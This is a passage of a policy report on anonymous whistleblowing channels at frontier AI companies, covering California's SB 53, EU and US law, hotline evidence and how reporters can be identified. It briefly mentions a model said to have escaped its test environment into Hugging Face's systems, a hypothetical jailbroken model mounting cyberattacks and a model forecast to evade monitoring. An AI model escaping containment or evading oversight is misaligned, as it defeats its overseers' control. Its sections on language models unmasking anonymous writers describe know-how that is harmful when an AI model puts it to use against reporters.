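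This last exclusion affects the hypothetical Bullock and Arnold used to show the gap in earlier law, in which a model can mount devastating cyberattacks after some jailbreaking. If a person directs the attack, the danger may not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53. But the company in the example also misrepresented its test results to the public. If those statements were misleading about whether it followed its own safety framework, the company broke SB 53, and any employee could report the breach with legal protection. An employee would therefore be better off reporting the false statements than the model's dangerous capabilities.

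### Good faith and reasonable cause

SB 53 lets a covered employee use the anonymous channel if she believes "in good faith" that her information indicates a danger or breach of the kinds the law covers. To be protected from retaliation, she needs "reasonable cause to believe" it. Good faith requires an honest belief, and reasonable cause also requires that the facts she had would lead a sensible person to the same belief. LawAI identified this mismatch between the two standards.

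The engineer whose test result is missing from the release report might report the omission as a breach of SB 53 if her test was part of a catastrophic-risk assessment that the company had to summarise. Her honest belief that someone hid the result is enough for her to use the channel.

Now suppose a colleague had emailed the team a week earlier to say that a fault had made the test result meaningless, and she had not read the email. Her manager guesses that she sent the report and drops her from launch meetings. If she sues, the company will argue that a reasonable engineer would have read the email before alleging a breach. If the court agrees, she has no retaliation claim under SB 53, even though she used the channel as the law allows. The older section 1102.5 would not help her, because it also requires reasonable cause.

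If nobody had told the team about the fault, she would probably have reasonable cause even though the result was meaningless, because the law protects reasonable mistakes. The gap affects people who are honest but careless, or who report a hunch because they cannot get the evidence to confirm it. An anonymous channel exists partly to collect such hunches, since an investigator with access to the logs can check them quickly.

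OpenAI promises to protect anyone who reports in good faith, which in principle covers the gap in legal protection, but an employee may not be able to enforce that promise in court.

An employee who does meet the standard has a strong position in court. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to how the company treated her. The company then has to prove, by the more demanding standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons anyway. She can also ask for a quick court order against the retaliation, and the judge must consider whether refusing one would discourage her colleagues from reporting. An appeal does not suspend the order. Reporting anonymously makes her case harder to prove, because she will usually have to show that the company knew or suspected she was the reporter.

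### What a violation costs

California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for violating the state's whistleblower protections. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large frontier developer, takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes.

SB 53 also sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. They apply to failures such as not reporting an incident, making a misleading statement or breaking the company's own safety framework, but not to failing to provide an anonymous channel. A developer that described its channel in its published framework could face these penalties for not running it, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to leave the channel out of the framework.

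A lawsuit by the employee is a bigger threat to a company than the fine, but commentators disagree about what an employee could win. LawAI expected a successful plaintiff to get damages as well as a court order. Luskin objected that SB 53 mentions attorney's fees and injunctions but does not specify back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, which are typical of whistleblower laws, and she expected this to produce more litigation. She also noted that SB 53 does not stop companies from requiring employees to take disputes to private arbitration. She thought some employees might do better with California's ordinary claim for wrongful discharge, which doesn't require the reported risk to be catastrophic.

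### Where OpenAI's policy falls short

OpenAI's January 2026 policy refers to SB 53 and links to the attorney general's page for whistleblowers. AIWI found that it met the law's core structural requirements but did not expressly commit the company to four others:

- monthly updates to the reporter during an investigation
- quarterly reports to officers and directors
- notice to employees of their rights under SB 53
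- a separate process when a report accuses senior leaders

The missing monthly updates are the most serious of these gaps for an employee who reports a concern. OpenAI's 30-day target applies only to misconduct, so a covered employee who reports an AI safety concern and has read only the policy would not know that the law may entitle her to an update every month.

AIWI's point about notice is weaker, because SB 53 lets a company display a notice in the workplace or send one every year, and the notice doesn't have to appear in a general policy on raising concerns. Its point about senior leaders also goes a little further than the law, which has the exception for accused officers and directors but doesn't require a separate process. AIWI acknowledged that OpenAI might already do all four things in practice.

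OpenAI's policy may go beyond SB 53 because it does not restrict the anonymous channel to covered employees. AIWI took this as a sign that OpenAI might regard its whole staff as covered. Opening the channel to more employees also helps the people who need anonymity most. LawAI warned that a company could identify a reporter more easily if only covered employees could use the channel.

### The European Union's rules

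The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, requires private employers with 50 or more workers to run an internal reporting channel. It applies across the economy, regardless of a company's computing power or revenue. Because the threshold applies to each legal entity, an American developer's small European subsidiary may fall below it.

An employer must acknowledge a report within seven days. It must assign an impartial person or department to follow up diligently, and give the reporter feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. California's SB 53 requires more frequent updates, every month, but it sets no deadline for the first reply and doesn't require the person handling the report to be impartial.

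The directive mainly guarantees confidentiality. Staff who handle reports may not reveal the reporter's identity to anyone else without the reporter's explicit consent, unless the law requires it for an investigation or court case. Each member state decides whether employers must accept and follow up anonymous reports. Spain requires internal channels to allow them. Under German law, employers should process anonymous reports but do not have to set up a channel for receiving them. Ireland, where several large American technology companies have their European headquarters, does not generally require employers to act on anonymous reports.

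A person who reports anonymously is still protected if her employer later identifies her and retaliates, provided she had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true when she reported it. The directive covers many people SB 53 leaves out, including contractors, former workers, job applicants and shareholders. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation because of their connection to the reporter. LawAI considered SB 53's failure to cover family members a particular weakness in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

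The directive protects people who report breaches of certain areas of EU law. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended this protection to people who report breaches of the Act itself. Before then, an employee worried about an AI system had to connect the problem to an area already on the list, such as product safety, consumer protection or data protection.

The parts of the AI Act most relevant to frontier companies require providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. An employee in Paris who had reasonable grounds to believe that her company had skipped a required evaluation could now report it internally with protection from dismissal, without having to estimate how many deaths it could cause. The directive also covers conduct that defeats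 the purpose of the rules without strictly breaking them, and breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to.

Its practical effect on frontier AI companies may still be modest. The protection works through each country's employment law, so it does little for a researcher whose contract and workplace are in California. The directive also covers only breaches of EU law, so an employee who believes that a model is dangerous but legal has no claim under it.

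### The federal gap in the United States

Federal law requires companies listed on US stock exchanges to have a procedure for anonymous employee complaints, but only about accounting and auditing. Congress created that duty in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Google's employees must therefore have an anonymous way to report false accounts, but federal law doesn't require one for reporting a dangerous model.

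Federal protection from retaliation is also patchy. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers "substantial and specific" dangers to the public, but it applies only to government employees. Sayidali and colleagues considered an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached Hugging Face's systems. They wrote that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body.

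Employees who report only internally also have no protection from retaliation under the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010. The Supreme Court decided this in 2018 in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*. Paul Somers, a vice-president at a company that owned data centres, told senior management about suspected breaches of securities law but did not tell the SEC. The company dismissed him, and he sued under Dodd-Frank. The Court ruled unanimously against him because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the SEC.

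Somers's case is relevant to AI companies because a misleading statement about a model's safety may also mislead investors. Dodd-Frank does not protect an employee from retaliation if she reports such a statement only through the company's hotline. At a listed company, Sarbanes-Oxley may still protect her because it covers internal reports. But she would have only 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and she could not get the double back pay that Dodd-Frank offers.

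The ruling gives employees a reason to go to a regulator before their employer, or at the same time. AIWI quotes advice from the National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, that insiders should generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by a company's lawyers. AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers accounted for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people report internally first, so they would make up most of the cases even if both routes carried the same risk. The figure therefore does not show that reporting internally is more dangerous.

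### Proposals in Congress

Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Chuck Grassley, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. It would protect current and former AI employees who disclose breaches of law or failures to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security, according to a sponsor's office (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025). It would cover internal and external reports, use a reasonable-belief standard and stop employers from forcing disputes under the act into arbitration. It would make employees safer using whatever channel their company already had, but would not require the company to set up an anonymous one.

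AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a research group, judged that the bill already met most of the requirements for strong AI whistleblower legislation (AIWI and CARMA, 2026). They proposed amendments to what people can report, who is protected, and the bill's penalties, remedies and reporting channels.

The bill went to the Senate's committee on health, education, labor and pensions and was still there in July 2026, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons tried a faster route by proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues said the amendment would extend the protections to contractors, although Luskin had read the original bill as already covering them.

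On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill, based on a version the committee had approved on 16 June and another the House had passed on 22 July. Neither the committee's announcement nor the titles of the nine divisions in the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) mention AI whistleblowers. One of the divisions could still contain a provision on them, and the last is called "Other Matters". Congress had not yet passed the bill on 8 December, so the protections were not law.

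Another bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections. A federal law could weaken California's channel requirement, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### New York

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety rules and report serious incidents to the state. It has no whistleblower section and does not require an internal channel.

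Employees in New York rely instead on the state's general whistleblower law, which in some ways protects them better than SB 53 protects Californians. It covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if they identify no breach of law. LawAI noted that significant harm to even one person can be enough. The RAISE Act indirectly extends this protection by making more conduct at AI companies unlawful, which gives employees more breaches to report.

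### How broad should the protection be?

The main argument for a narrow law is that it should improve the quality of reports. LawAI acknowledged that the people responsible for critical safety incidents are likely to be the best placed to assess the risks, so protecting only them should produce better-informed reports. A high threshold may also keep a channel for catastrophic dangers from filling up with ordinary product complaints. California's legislators limited which companies the law covers for a separate reason, which was to avoid burdening smaller developers behind the frontier.

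Critics of SB 53 argue that its limits will also deter people with serious concerns. Luskin called its definitions unprecedented in whistleblower law and predicted that companies would exploit every qualification in court. Before reporting, an employee has to judge whether she is covered, whether the danger is catastrophic and whether her evidence gives her reasonable cause.

Sayidali and colleagues argued that "substantial and specific danger" is a workable alternative because federal law has used the phrase for decades, and courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. This experience comes mostly from government employment. It shows that judges can apply the phrase, but not how many weak reports AI companies would receive under it.

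A narrow scope is harder to justify for an internal channel than for disclosure to outsiders. A mistaken report to a regulator or a journalist may expose trade secrets or security weaknesses, whereas a mistaken internal report takes some of an investigator's time, and the information stays inside the company. A legislature could therefore open the internal channel to every employee and contractor, and protect anyone who uses it in good faith, while keeping a stricter standard for outside disclosures.

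## Does anonymous reporting work in practice?

Anonymous reports often prove correct, but researchers have not shown that adding an anonymous channel makes a company safer. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary corporate hotlines, where people complain about colleagues, stolen money and workplace hazards. The few experiments on whether anonymity encourages people to report have had mixed results.

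### Companies that receive more reports

In the main study of internal hotlines, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. A hotline vendor supplied the records, which covered how much information each report contained, how long management took to review it and what came of it. Companies that received more reports tended to face fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and for smaller amounts.

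The differences were modest. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* gives figures from a 2018 version of the research, in which hotline use included the number of reports, how much detail people gave and how often managers followed up. It compares companies one standard deviation apart in use, roughly the gap between an average company and one that ranks above five-sixths of the others. The heavier user had 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 9.1% less in settlements. Over three years, the difference in lawsuits was 6.9%, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra.

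These figures are correlations, and good management could explain them. A company with honest managers may break fewer laws and have staff who are more willing to report. Ethical Systems noted that the heaviest users tended to be smaller, older and more profitable companies. Researchers can adjust for size and profit, but managers' honesty is much harder to measure. A hotline may also help a company settle grievances privately before they become lawsuits, which would reduce litigation without necessarily reducing harm.

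The companies with the most hotline reports had fewer lawsuits, which suggests that the number of reports does not mainly reflect the amount of misconduct.

The study provides less evidence about anonymity, because its main result covers all internal reports, including those from people who gave their names. It also had no comparable group of companies without an anonymous option, since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act already required listed companies to accept anonymous complaints about accounting.

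### How often anonymous reports prove correct

The most detailed recent statistics come from NAVEX, a company that sells hotlines. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports made in 2025 to 4,052 organisations with about 77 million employees. NAVEX also supplied the data for Stubben and Welch's study and the tool for Anthropic's reporting channel. It has a commercial interest in showing that hotlines work, although some of its figures are unflattering.

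At the median organisation in NAVEX's data, 55% of reports were anonymous. Safecall (2026), another hotline seller, gives a figure of 56% for its own cases. The anonymous share of all reports in NAVEX's data is lower, at roughly 28% when its figures for each subject are weighted by the number of reports. Larger organisations generally have lower rates, and NAVEX also counts reports made in person or by email, which are rarely anonymous. At the median organisation, 71% of reports through web forms were anonymous, compared with 50% of those by telephone.

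NAVEX calls a report substantiated if the organisation found it at least partly correct. The median substantiation rate was 50% for named reports and 34% for anonymous ones. These rates leave out cases that investigators closed for lack of information. Investigators probably close anonymous reports for this reason more often, because they cannot always ask the reporter follow-up questions, so the true gap may be wider.

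Part of the gap probably comes from what people choose to report anonymously. NAVEX's figures for all reports on a subject, whichever organisation received them, show large differences:

| Subject of report | Share made anonymously | Share substantiated |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 40% | 32% |
| Harassment | 41% | 45% |
| Workplace civility | 43% | 48% |
| Health and safety | 30% | 64% |
| Product quality and safety | 18% | 69% |
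| Data privacy and protection | 8% | 74% |
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 7% | 83% |

Anonymity alone cannot explain a low substantiation rate. People often stay anonymous when they complain about how a colleague treated them, and such complaints are hard to prove whoever makes them. They usually give their names when they report an immediate danger, which an investigator can often confirm by looking. Organisations also substantiated only 16% of retaliation complaints, although most of the people who made them gave their names. They substantiated 39% of web reports and 33% of telephone reports, although web reports were more often anonymous.

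Even at a 34% substantiation rate, a company that ignored anonymous reports would miss many real problems. Suppose a company resolves 100 reports and matches the medians, so that 55 are anonymous. It would substantiate about 19 of those and about 23 of the 45 named reports, so nearly half of its substantiated reports would be anonymous. The statistics cannot show how many of the anonymous reporters would have given their names if they had no other choice.

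Many anonymous reporters also never return to answer questions, and an anonymous mailbox like OpenAI's helps an investigator only if the reporter opens it again. At the median organisation, the reporter went back to the system at least once in 31% of anonymous cases, up from 26% in 2024 but below the 2019 peak of 36%.

The organisation that receives a report decides whether it is correct, so a low substantiation rate may mean that the reports were weak or that the organisation was reluctant to admit a problem.

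### Frauds that tips uncover

Tips uncover more known frauds than any other method. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories that the association's members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips led to 43% of the detections. Internal audit, the next most common method, accounted for 15%.

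Employees gave 55% of the tips, and anonymous sources gave 14%. Anonymous tips therefore featured in about 6% of all the frauds. The 14% share is far below the anonymous share at hotlines, partly because many people who suspect a fraud tell someone they know. Of those who told a person instead of using a formal channel, 32% first told their direct supervisor.

Organisations with a formal reporting mechanism had a median loss of $100,000, and their frauds lasted a median of 11 months. The figures for organisations without one were $150,000 and 17 months. As with lawsuits, better management may explain some of the difference. The examiners also chose which cases to submit, and could submit only detected frauds. If most frauds stay hidden, tips may catch only a small fraction of the total.

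### Does anonymity bring in more reports?

The evidence is mixed on whether people report more when anonymity protects them from punishment. Kaplan and Schultz, in *Intentions to Report Questionable Acts*, examined whether adding an anonymous channel could make a reporting system less effective overall. Guthrie (2008), in a later review of the evidence, *The Effects of Reputation Threat and Whistle-Blowing Report Source*, cites their work as a sign that such a channel may reduce people's intention to report by any route. Perhaps people who know a hotline exists feel less obliged to speak to a manager, and then do not use the hotline either. In studies of this kind, people say what they would do in an imagined situation, and they may behave differently when their own job is at risk.

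Economists have also studied whistleblower protection in laboratory games, with players as managers and employees. In one game, some employees could report fraud anonymously, some were immune from punishment by the manager, and some had both protections. Stronger protection made employees more willing to expose fraud and managers less likely to commit it. But managers and employees also trusted each other less and cooperated less productively, which resembles the fear that a product team will stop inviting safety staff to its meetings.

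Another experiment, reported in *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020), found no such deterrent effect. Employees protected from retaliation reported more misbehaviour, but the predicted improvements in detection and deterrence did not appear. Unfounded claims and less informative reports explained only part of the shortfall. The experiment tested legal protection, not anonymity, but an anonymous channel could fail in the same way if it attracted more reports without helping anyone identify the true ones.

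How safe a channel feels may matter as much as whether it exists. In online experiments reported in *The design and evaluation of an anonymous, two-way, ethics management reporting system* (Young, 2015), participants thought online systems protected anonymity significantly better than telephone hotlines or a manager's open door. That fits NAVEX's finding that people who use web forms are the most likely to withhold their names. The experiments measured only people's beliefs, though, and a web form may be less anonymous than it looks.

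Some channels also fail before anyone reads a report. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes Soltes's field study of almost 250 firms, in which 20% of attempts to report misconduct met at least one obstacle. Web links led to the wrong page, emails bounced and telephone lines were dead. One person who answered the phone did not know the number was the company's whistleblowing hotline. A company can find such faults cheaply by sending itself test reports.

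### Do recipients take anonymous reports less seriously?

A widely publicised experiment suggested that company directors take anonymous reports less seriously, but its data are unreliable. *Effects of Anonymous Whistle-Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats* (Hunton and Rose, 2011) described a test with 83 audit committee members, who oversee a company's accounts on behalf of its board. They supposedly found an allegation less credible when it was anonymous and assigned fewer resources to investigating it.

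The journal retracted the article in 2015. James Hunton had generated the data and did not provide evidence that they were valid, according to Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015). His university had already found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies. His co-author, Jacob Rose, requested the retraction. The finding is still easy to cite by mistake because the economics index EconPapers has listed the abstract without a retraction notice.

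Better evidence comes from chief audit executives, who run companies' internal audit departments and often investigate reports for the board. Guthrie gave 47 of them and 47 deputies a case about an allegation of false financial reporting, telling some that the allegation was anonymous and others that it came from a named person. They rated the anonymous report as less credible but did not assign significantly fewer resources to it. Their comments suggested that they had deliberately set aside their doubts and intended to investigate fully.

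The published version is Guthrie, Norman and Rose (2012), *Chief Audit Executives' Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations*. It reports a smaller sample of 79 participants, who also thought anonymous reports were less credible. Rose co-authored this article too, but sought retractions only of papers for which Hunton had collected the data.

Guthrie also compared her results with Hunton and Rose's and suggested that audit executives might be more diligent than directors. That comparison no longer holds, so it is still unclear how directors treat anonymous reports. Her own result is also limited because participants were allocating imaginary resources to a written case, and an overworked compliance team might act on its doubts more readily.

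Conversation seems to reduce those doubts. In another of Young's experiments, participants evaluated a simulated exchange between an investigator and an employee reporting financial wrongdoing. Two-way communication narrowed the difference in credibility between anonymous and named reporters. This is a good reason to prefer an anonymous mailbox to a one-way form, provided that reporters return to the mailbox.

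### The SEC and retaliation figures

AIWI describes the dilemma facing AI employees with two statistics: about 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers first reported internally, and more than 90% of retaliation cases involve people who reported internally. Neither figure measures the risk of using an internal channel.

The 75% figure dates from 2021 and covers people whose tips to the SEC succeeded. It leaves out employees whose companies fixed the problem, because they had no reason to go to the SEC, and employees who gave up after their managers ignored or punished them. The share of all worried employees who report internally first could therefore be higher. *Call on AI Companies* makes the plausible but untested prediction that AI staff will behave similarly because research depends on discussion.

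The origin of the second figure is uncertain. AIWI credits it to Kohn and colleagues' research on federal whistleblower cases in its review of OpenAI's policy, but gives 95% in its article on Anthropic's policy and describes the cases as documented by the SEC. These are different groups of cases, although both figures support the same conclusion.

Even an exact figure would not measure the risk of retaliation, because it leaves out everyone who reported without suffering it. The invented numbers below describe three industries, each with 1,000 people who raise a concern and 100 who suffer retaliation. In all three, 90% of the retaliation cases involve people who reported internally first.

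| Invented industry | Reported internally first | Retaliation among them | Went outside first | Retaliation among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 90 (10%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| B | 750 | 90 (12%) | 250 | 10 (4%) |
| C | 950 | 90 (9.5%) | 50 | 10 (20%) |

In industry A, reporting internally and reporting externally are equally risky. In B, reporting internally is three times as risky as reporting externally, and in C it is less than half as risky. The 90% figure is consistent with all three industries, so a worker who knew only that figure could not tell which route was riskier.

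The two real figures together don't establish that AI employees work in industry B, where three-quarters of people report internally, because the 75% covers people with successful SEC tips and the 90% covers people in retaliation cases. To compare the risks, researchers would need to follow everyone who raised a concern, including those who never complained about what happened next.

The statistics would also need to separate anonymous reports from named ones, and neither does. An employee who emails her manager and one who uses an anonymous hotline both count as internal reporters, though the manager knows whom to punish only in the first case. The figures are a reason to be careful about reporting internally under one's own name, but they provide little evidence of how dangerous a well-designed anonymous channel is.

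### What AI company staff say

There is little direct evidence from AI companies. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes an anonymous survey of AI employees, which found that they either did not know of channels for reporting concerns or feared retaliation if they used them. The paper gives neither the number of respondents nor any percentages.

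Its quotations are still informative. One employee knew of no government channels and believed that using one would have breached confidentiality agreements with the company. Another thought that anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for urgent and significant concerns, but would have preferred "more direct and structured channels if they existed". Someone with that view might use a good internal channel if they knew about and trusted it.

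In interviews with insiders, AIWI found both distrust and ignorance of company systems. Some insiders suspected that reporting would achieve nothing, a problem anonymity cannot solve. Every insider AIWI had spoken to wanted companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI had an "okay" impression of at least one company's system from its conversations but did not name the company.

The survey and the interviews are not independent, because AIWI, under its earlier name OAISIS, was one of the organisations behind the paper and planned to publish the full survey results. People who answer questions from a group that supports whistleblowers may also be more worried than their colleagues. The answers show that some employees lack information and trust, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

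Both sources are also out of date. They are from mid-2025, before California's SB 53 required large developers to tell covered employees about their rights. That requirement may have raised awareness, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees in autumn 2026 may have lowered trust. A new survey would need separate questions about whether staff know about the anonymous channel, whether they believe it hides their identity and whether they expect anyone to act on a report.

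### From fraud to forecasts

Many AI safety concerns are forecasts, whereas fraud has usually begun by the time someone reports it and often leaves payments and altered documents that an investigator can check. A warning that a model could help someone attack a power grid may be sound even if no attack happens, so a company cannot substantiate it the way it would a theft. NAVEX's substantiation rates and ACFE's detection figures are therefore poor guides to how useful such warnings would be. The link Stubben and Welch found between reporting and lawsuits is also a poor guide, because a company could ignore warnings about a rare catastrophe for years without being sued.

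Some AI safety reports contain ordinary factual claims. An investigator can check the engineer's claim that her result is missing from the release report by comparing that report with the logs, much as an inspector can check a claim that a machine is missing a safety guard. Hotline data are encouraging for claims like this, because organisations substantiated 64% of health and safety reports. If she adds that the model will probably evade monitoring after release, she is making a forecast, and the hotline data don't show how well organisations can assess forecasts.

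Findings about how people behave should carry over better. Fear of a manager, doubts about an unknown source and reluctance to log back in depend little on whether the report is about fraud or a dangerous model. Anonymity may reduce credibility even more for forecasts, because a reader who cannot check a prediction against records is likely to rely more on who made it, and an anonymous forecaster cannot point to her earlier successes. She can still explain her reasoning in enough detail for another specialist to judge it. The US aviation reporting system, which collects accounts of hazards before they cause a crash, is probably a closer precedent than a fraud hotline.

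Better statistics from AI companies would help, but they would cover few reports. NAVEX's median is 1.65 reports a year for every 100 employees. At that rate, an AI company with 4,000 staff would receive about 66 reports a year, and roughly half would concern workplace conduct. Even several years of records from one company would probably contain too few safety reports to show whether its anonymous channel had prevented a serious accident.

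## How can a channel hide who is reporting, and how can that be checked?

A channel can hide a reporter's device and network, and outsiders can check much of that protection. It can do far less about the contents of a report, which may point to one team or person however it is sent.

### Devices, networks and records

A company can most easily identify a reporter through its own equipment. Software on a work laptop may record which pages she opens, and the office network may log a connection to the hotline even when encryption hides the message. OpenAI gives staff a shortcut link to its Integrity Line in addition to the public address. Companies run shortcuts of this kind on their own servers, which could record who uses them. A reporter can largely avoid being identified in these ways by typing the address of a public page into her own device, away from the office.

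The hotline's server still receives the address of her home connection, which her internet provider can match to her household. Tor, a network of volunteer-run relays, hides that address. The Tor Browser encrypts each message in layers and sends it through several relays, so no single relay has both her address and the message's destination. The *Threat model* for GlobaLeaks, a free whistleblowing program, classes a user as anonymous only if she uses the Tor Browser and withholds her name. It classes someone who uses an ordinary browser as "confidential", even if she never gives a name, because third parties might log her address.

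Tor leaves a smaller gap, because someone watching a network can see that a person is using Tor but not what for. The published list of attacks on SecureDrop, which news organisations use to receive documents from sources, includes matching Tor activity with visits to the information page and the arrival of a submission. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *How the Tor traffic confirmation attack affects SecureDrop users* describes an attack on Tor itself, in which the attackers ran relays and altered the traffic to learn who was using Tor to do what. An AI company probably could not do this to an employee at home, but it might notice if she opened Tor on the office network an hour before a report arrived.

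The company that runs a hotline may hold connection logs, call recordings and every message in the anonymous mailbox. A court can order the company to hand these over, but the company can't produce records it never collected or has already deleted. GlobaLeaks therefore deletes reports after 90 days by default. That may be too soon for an AI company, because an investigation into a model could take longer, and an employee who sues over retaliation might need the messages to prove what she reported.

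SecureDrop has no third party between source and journalist, which puts a news organisation in a strong position to challenge a legal order for data. SecureDrop's developers accept that no technical measure can stop legal threats. The arrangement helps because a newspaper wants to protect its sources, but an AI company running the same software would hold the data about its own critics.

Attached files can also identify a reporter. A document may contain its author's name or the time somebody last saved it. GlobaLeaks does not remove this metadata by default, because its developers consider it part of the original evidence. They advise recipients to give outside parties a printed copy, which contains only what a reader can see. A printout may still identify the reporter if the company gave each employee a slightly different version of the document.

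Timing is harder to disguise. A report that arrives an hour after a meeting points to the people who attended, and mailbox login times may suggest the reporter's time zone or work schedule. A channel can deliver reports in weekly batches without timestamps, and a reporter can wait before writing. Both measures delay the report, so they are of little use when a model is due to launch the next day.

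### How many people could have written it?

GlobaLeaks' developers warn that they cannot protect someone whose submission identifies her as the "unique owner or recent viewer" of the information. Most reports reveal less. Entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, can be used to compare them. An observer learns one bit from the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the suspects into two equally likely halves. With *N* equally likely suspects, the uncertainty is log₂ *N* bits.

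Suppose a company has 400 staff and a report gives no hint of which one wrote it. The uncertainty is log₂ 400, or 8.6 bits, so a manager would need the answers to eight or nine yes-or-no questions to find the reporter. If the report mentions a test result that only 12 people saw, the uncertainty falls to log₂ 12, or 3.6 bits, and the manager needs about five fewer answers.

Now suppose one of the 12 had already objected openly to leaving the result out of the release report. The manager thinks there is a 60% chance that she is the reporter and divides the other 40% equally among her 11 colleagues, giving each about 3.6%. When the probabilities differ, the uncertainty is the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over all the suspects:

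0.6 × log₂(1/0.6) + 11 × 0.0364 × log₂(1/0.0364) ≈ 0.44 + 1.91 ≈ 2.4 bits

Raising 2 to this power gives about five, so the manager is as uncertain as if there were five equally likely suspects, even though 12 people saw the result. The reporter is slightly worse off than the engineer on the team of six, whose anonymity set gives 2.6 bits if nobody stands out.

The figure of five still makes the objector look safer than she is, because a manager who wants to punish someone will pick the most likely suspect. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) uses a measure that captures this better, the "suspect set", which is the smallest group whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the suspect set has six members when all 12 people are equally likely to have sent the report, and only one after she objects openly. She is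 the main suspect even if one of the other 11 sent the report, so an anonymous report can put an outspoken colleague at risk.

Finding the 12 people may take a company little effort. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT to hunt down internal leakers* summarises a report, based on one unnamed source, that OpenAI's security team investigates press leaks by giving the news article to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents, Slack and email. The tool finds files or channels containing the published information and shows who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. The same search would work on Integrity Line reports, though nothing suggests that OpenAI has used it on them.

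The best way to enlarge the group of people who could have made a report is to let more people see test results before anyone has a reason to report them. Afterwards, the reporter can leave out details that few people know, or cite a document that many have read. The case manager can also request the logs of every test in a series, so that the request doesn't reveal which test the report was about. In its EU appendix, OpenAI promises to protect a reporter's identity and information from which someone could deduce it. To keep that promise, a case manager would have to edit many reports before passing them on.

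### Can a language model recognise the writer?

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newest AI models can often identify a writer from a single text. Until recently, identifying a writer from style usually required a specialist and a short list of suspects. The study used 15,136 anonymous peer reviews written in 2020 for ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had ever been public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time without web access, writing samples or a list of candidates. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving it a list of 3,672 possible names raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%.

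These reviews are a worrying comparison for AI employees because, like many safety reports, they are technical criticism by machine-learning specialists. In tests on recent public writing, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it reported confidence of at least 25%, so a manager could ignore its less confident guesses and act on the rest. The manager would also usually get an answer, since the models refused fewer than 2% of requests.

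The results depended heavily on how much of a person's writing was probably in the model's training data. Desai and colleagues had each model rate its familiarity with a name from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3 and none by people it rated 0. It also did better on longer texts, identifying who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. An engineer who has published little and writes a short report is therefore much less likely to be identified than a well-known researcher who writes a long one.

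If an employee has published little, an employer can compare an anonymous report with the employee's private writing instead. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, tested a comparable situation with news articles. Their system measured features such as sentence length, vocabulary and punctuation, then asked a language model whether a particular journalist had written an article. It scored 0.827 with 500 earlier articles by that journalist and 0.674 with ten, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. Years of Slack messages and emails could give a company a sample comparable in size to the 500 articles, although people may write differently in a chat than in a formal report.

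What people write about can also reveal who they are. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, identified people mainly this way. Their AI agent searched the web for 33 scientists whose partly redacted interviews Anthropic had published, and by the researchers' own judgement it correctly identified nine. In a larger test, it correctly identified 67% of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, and 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each search cost between $1 and $4. These users had linked to their real profiles before the researchers removed the links, so they were probably easier to find than someone trying to hide.

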